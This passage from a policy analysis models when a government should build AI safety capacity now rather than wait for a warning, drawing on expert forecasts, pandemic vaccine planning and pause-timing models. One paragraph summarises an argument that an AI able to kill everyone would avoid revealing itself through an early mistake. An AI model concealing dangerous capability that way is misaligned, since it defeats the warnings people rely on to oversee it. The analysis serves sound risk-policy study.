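Δ = h[e^(−wL) − e^(−hL)]/(h − w)

When the danger is real, the government pays C whichever it chooses. When it isn't, only a government that started early pays. It should start now if

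pDΔ > (1 − p)C

The value of waiting is (1 − p)C − pDΔ, or zero if that is negative.

Suppose p is 0.1, w is 0.2 and h is 0.5. The warning then takes five years on average to arrive, and the harm follows an average of two years later. The last column of the table shows the smallest loss, as a multiple of C, that justifies starting now.

| Building lag | Too late if started now | Too late if started at the warning | Δ | Break-even D/C |
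|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1% | 22% | 0.21 | 43 |
| 1 year | 4% | 39% | 0.35 | 25 |
| 3 years | 23% | 78% | 0.54 | 17 |
| 5 years | 44% | 92% | 0.48 | 19 |
| 10 years | 78% | 99% | 0.21 | 42 |

The case for starting now is strongest for capacity that takes about three years to build (ln(h/w)/(h − w) = 3.05 years with these inputs). If it takes six months, a government that waits will usually still have time after the warning. If it takes ten years, a government that waits will almost certainly be too late, but one that starts now usually will be too. Britain and the United States took about a year to reach a first useful test, and the EU took more than five years to go from a proposed law to enforceable powers. The break-even ratio is about 25 for testing capacity and 20 for enforceable powers.

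In this model, the only start dates worth considering are today and the day of the warning. Each year without a warning makes the danger less likely, so if starting isn't worthwhile today, it won't become worthwhile until a warning comes. After five such years, p falls from 10 percent to about 4 percent, and the break-even ratio for three-year capacity rises from 17 to 45.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments. The paper calls the letter premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them. However, years without significant harm are reassuring only about dangers that would have given a warning.

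Expert forecasts suggest that warnings may take longer than five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a mid-2026 survey in which the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Experts thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035. With that event as the warning, w would be about 0.07. The break-even ratio for ten-year capacity would drop from 42 to 16, because a government that started now would have a much better chance of finishing in time. The ratio for six-month capacity would barely change.

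The other inputs matter at least as much. The same experts estimated a 10 percent chance that an AI catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and a 2 percent chance if it progresses slowly. Lowering p from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the break-even ratio for three-year capacity from 17 to 90. If p stays at 0.1 but harm follows the warning after an average of 20 years instead of two, the ratio is 87, because a government that waited would usually have time to build.

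### When no usable warning comes

The model so far assumes that a real danger always gives a warning and that the government acts on it. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the risk of human extinction from AI, disputes the first assumption. It argues that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake first, so any warning would have to come from a weaker AI. People might then learn the wrong lesson. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies could argue for hurrying to build AI that defends against pandemics.

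*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists other ways for a warning to fail. It might come too late, or harm might grow so gradually that people get used to it. Investigators might be unable to tell whether AI had helped design a virus. Even a clear case might lead governments to buy more AI for defense instead of restraining its development. According to the post, society has done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic, even after COVID-19 caused an estimated 15 million to 35 million extra deaths. Tan adds that in a race between countries, a warning could even speed up deployment if each country believed its own AI was safer than its rival's.

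The calculation is the same whether the warning never comes or the government ignores it. If a share q of real dangers give a warning that the government acts on, it should start now when

pD[Δ + (1 − q)e^(−hL)] > (1 − pq)C

The next table gives the break-even D/C with the original inputs.

| Building lag | Every danger gives a usable warning | Half do | None do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 43 | 16 | 10 |
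| 3 years | 17 | 15 | 13 |
| 10 years | 42 | 44 | 45 |

Unreliable warnings matter most for capacity that is quick to build. A government can safely put off a six-month project only if it can count on being warned and on responding. If no warning will come, the peak at three years disappears, and the case for starting early is strongest for the quickest projects. These figures assume that finished capacity still works when nobody heeds the warning, which would not be true of a testing team whose findings ministers ignored.

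### Upkeep and obsolete skills

The closest worked example comes from pandemic planning. In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) compared expanding vaccine production in advance with expanding it once a pandemic starts. For $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year afterward, the world could have enough capacity to vaccinate 70 percent of its population within six months. They estimated this would be worth over $500 billion more than waiting, even allowing for vaccines that fail.

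Records of epidemics go back to 1600, which made it possible to estimate the chance of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 at about 1 percent a year. Nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI. Vaccines also save lives when they arrive late, whereas the warning model treats late safety capacity as useless. If late capacity prevented half the loss, the break-even ratio for a three-year project would rise from 17 to 33.

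Upkeep in the vaccine program costs about 8 percent of the initial investment each year. If an early start also means paying for ten years of upkeep at that rate, whether or not the danger is real, the ratio for three-year safety capacity rises from 17 to 32. An office of experts is more expensive to keep because most of its cost is salaries. If C is three years of running costs, paying for ten more years raises the ratio to 78. With the American center's budget of $15 million a year, C would be $45 million, and the office would have to prevent a loss of about $3.5 billion.

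Upkeep spending covers more than keeping a plant open. *Framework contract signed under EU4Health to guarantee a fast response* (2023), from HaDEA, the European Union's health agency, describes contracts that require vaccine makers to keep their plants up to date and their staff trained so that they can make 325 million doses a year in an emergency. HaDEA (2022) gave the program's yearly budget as €160 million, or about half a euro per dose of yearly capacity.

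Skills can become obsolete even with good upkeep. Suppose that each year after the capacity is finished, there is an 18 percent chance that AI changes enough to make it useless, and that the government can build it only once. The ratio for three-year capacity then rises to 47. The government should wait for the warning before building six-month capacity, even if it costs nothing, because capacity built today would probably be out of date by the time the harm occurs, while capacity built after the warning would be up to date.

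### How much the capacity must achieve

An office may be ready in time and still prevent only part of the loss. If it prevents a fifth of it, the ratio for three-year capacity rises from 17 to 83.

For an extreme catastrophe, however, the cost of the office hardly matters. Losing a tenth of humanity would mean about 800 million deaths, or a loss of about $1 quadrillion at the $1.3 million per life that Glennerster and colleagues use. That is more than three million times the cost of running a $100 million office for three years. Even with p at 2 percent, the office would pay for itself if it prevented about 1/40,000 of the expected loss.

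This argument for any particular office is weaker than it appears, because almost any proposal with a tiny chance of helping would pass the same test, including several that need the same scarce experts. An office might also do harm, for example by giving officials false confidence in a dangerous model, and a small chance of this could outweigh a one-in-40,000 chance of benefit. The ratios are more useful for choosing which capacity to build first than for showing that a particular office is worth having.

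### Capacity that the government can halt or reuse

Halting construction saves money if the government learns in time that the danger isn't real. Suppose that, when there is no danger, researchers establish its absence at a yearly rate of 0.2, the same rate at which warnings arrive when the danger is real. The government spreads its payments evenly and stops as soon as it learns there is no danger. The break-even ratio then falls from 43 to 41 for six-month capacity, from 17 to 12 for three-year capacity and from 42 to 18 for ten-year capacity. The right to stop is worth most in a long build, as in Milne and Whalley's model of the suspension option. But researchers may find it much harder to show that advanced AI is safe than to find that a particular model is dangerous, so the actual saving could be smaller.

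Finding another use for the capacity is more dependable. If other work recovers half of C when the danger isn't real, the ratio for three-year capacity falls to about 8. For instance, a testing team could check the AI that hospitals and government departments buy. Other work can also show whether the capacity functions. Some reserve vaccine capacity failed during COVID-19, at one plant because of contamination. Glennerster and colleagues recommend encouraging reserve plants to make other vaccines, partly to monitor them.

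### Doing the slow, cheap work first

A government can choose something between building everything and building nothing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* models a similar choice for a company, which can adopt AI now, run a pilot or wait. Adopting now brings in money immediately but commits the company to a system that may benefit from only part of AI's later progress. A pilot earns nothing at first, but the company learns skills that make later adoption more profitable.

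In one example, a system installed today would capture 20 percent of later progress. Adopting now is worth −0.098, waiting is worth 0.014, and a pilot is worth 0.117 after its cost of 0.12. The pilot would be worth more than waiting at any cost below 0.223. If the system captured 80 percent instead, adopting now would be the best choice, worth 0.358. More uncertainty about progress makes waiting and piloting more valuable but doesn't change the value of adopting now. The amounts have no real-world units, and the inputs are illustrative ones chosen by Gaurav Tewari, who wrote the paper and works for a firm that invests in AI.

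The warning model has a similar middle option. Suppose safety capacity takes three years to build, but the first year's work costs only a tenth of the total. That work might include drafting a law, recruiting a few leaders and negotiating access to models. The government could do it now and leave the rest until a warning arrives. With the original inputs, this plan is best when D is between 7 and 20 times C. Below 7 times C, the government should wait for a warning before starting, and above 20 times C, it should build the full capacity without waiting.

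As in Roberts and Weitzman's model of learning by building, a cheap first stage can be worth starting when the whole project is not. Here the first stage saves time instead of providing information about costs. If it cost a third of the total, it would never be the best choice, because it would save too little money to justify the protection it gave up. The early work must also remain useful until the warning comes. Tewari makes the same point about pilots, arguing that knowing how to measure the quality of an AI's work stays useful longer than knowing one model's interface.

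### When later work is more productive

Gan considers a different reason to delay: safety researchers may achieve more once they have stronger AI to study. Gan's model has no warning to wait for, because everyone already knows the danger. In one version, an AI developer can stop capability research once, for 12 months, and move that computing power to safety. The developer must choose when to do so during the 18 months it would otherwise take to build AI that surpasses top human experts.

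If the developer pauses at once, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent, and no later date does better. Pausing at once is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. If half of the early knowledge also becomes useless by the end, the best date moves to month 9, but waiting until month 9 reduces the chance of catastrophe by only three percentage points more than pausing at once (48 instead of 45).

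Waiting too long is a bigger mistake than starting too early. A pause late in the 18 months can raise the risk, because the developer spends longer with a dangerous model and has little remaining risk to reduce. Gan's developer can aim for month 9 because it knows the timetable. A government that doesn't know how fast AI will progress has more reason to start early, even if its first safety work is less productive.

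Gan examines a rule that reserves most computing power for customers and safety research. The rule delays AI development by a year. If the safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because each dangerous model stays in use for longer.

Slowing AI can still make safety capacity more useful. In the warning model, halving both w and h has the same effect as halving the building lag. A government that now started building capacity that takes ten years would then be too late 44 percent of the time instead of 78 percent. *Technology Speed Limits* describes how restraint today also preserves the option of halting later if people learn that the technology is too dangerous.

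### Common mistakes

- Using one lag for every measure. A plan that combines six-month and ten-year projects has an average lag of just over five years, which gives a break-even ratio of about 19. The actual ratios are 43 and 42. Each project needs its own calculation.
- Comparing an early start only with never building. Six-month capacity that would prevent a loss of 20 times its cost is better than no capacity. With reliable warnings, though, the government should wait for one before building it.
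- Assuming that work begins on the day of the warning. If the government takes a year to approve the money, the ratio for six-month capacity falls from 43 to 17.
- Taking p from one event and D from another. The 62 percent forecast is for an event that might kill 50 people, so it can't be multiplied by the loss from a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions.
- Expecting a warning to arrive without anyone looking for it. A government that waits for a warning before hiring testers may get its first one from the harm itself.
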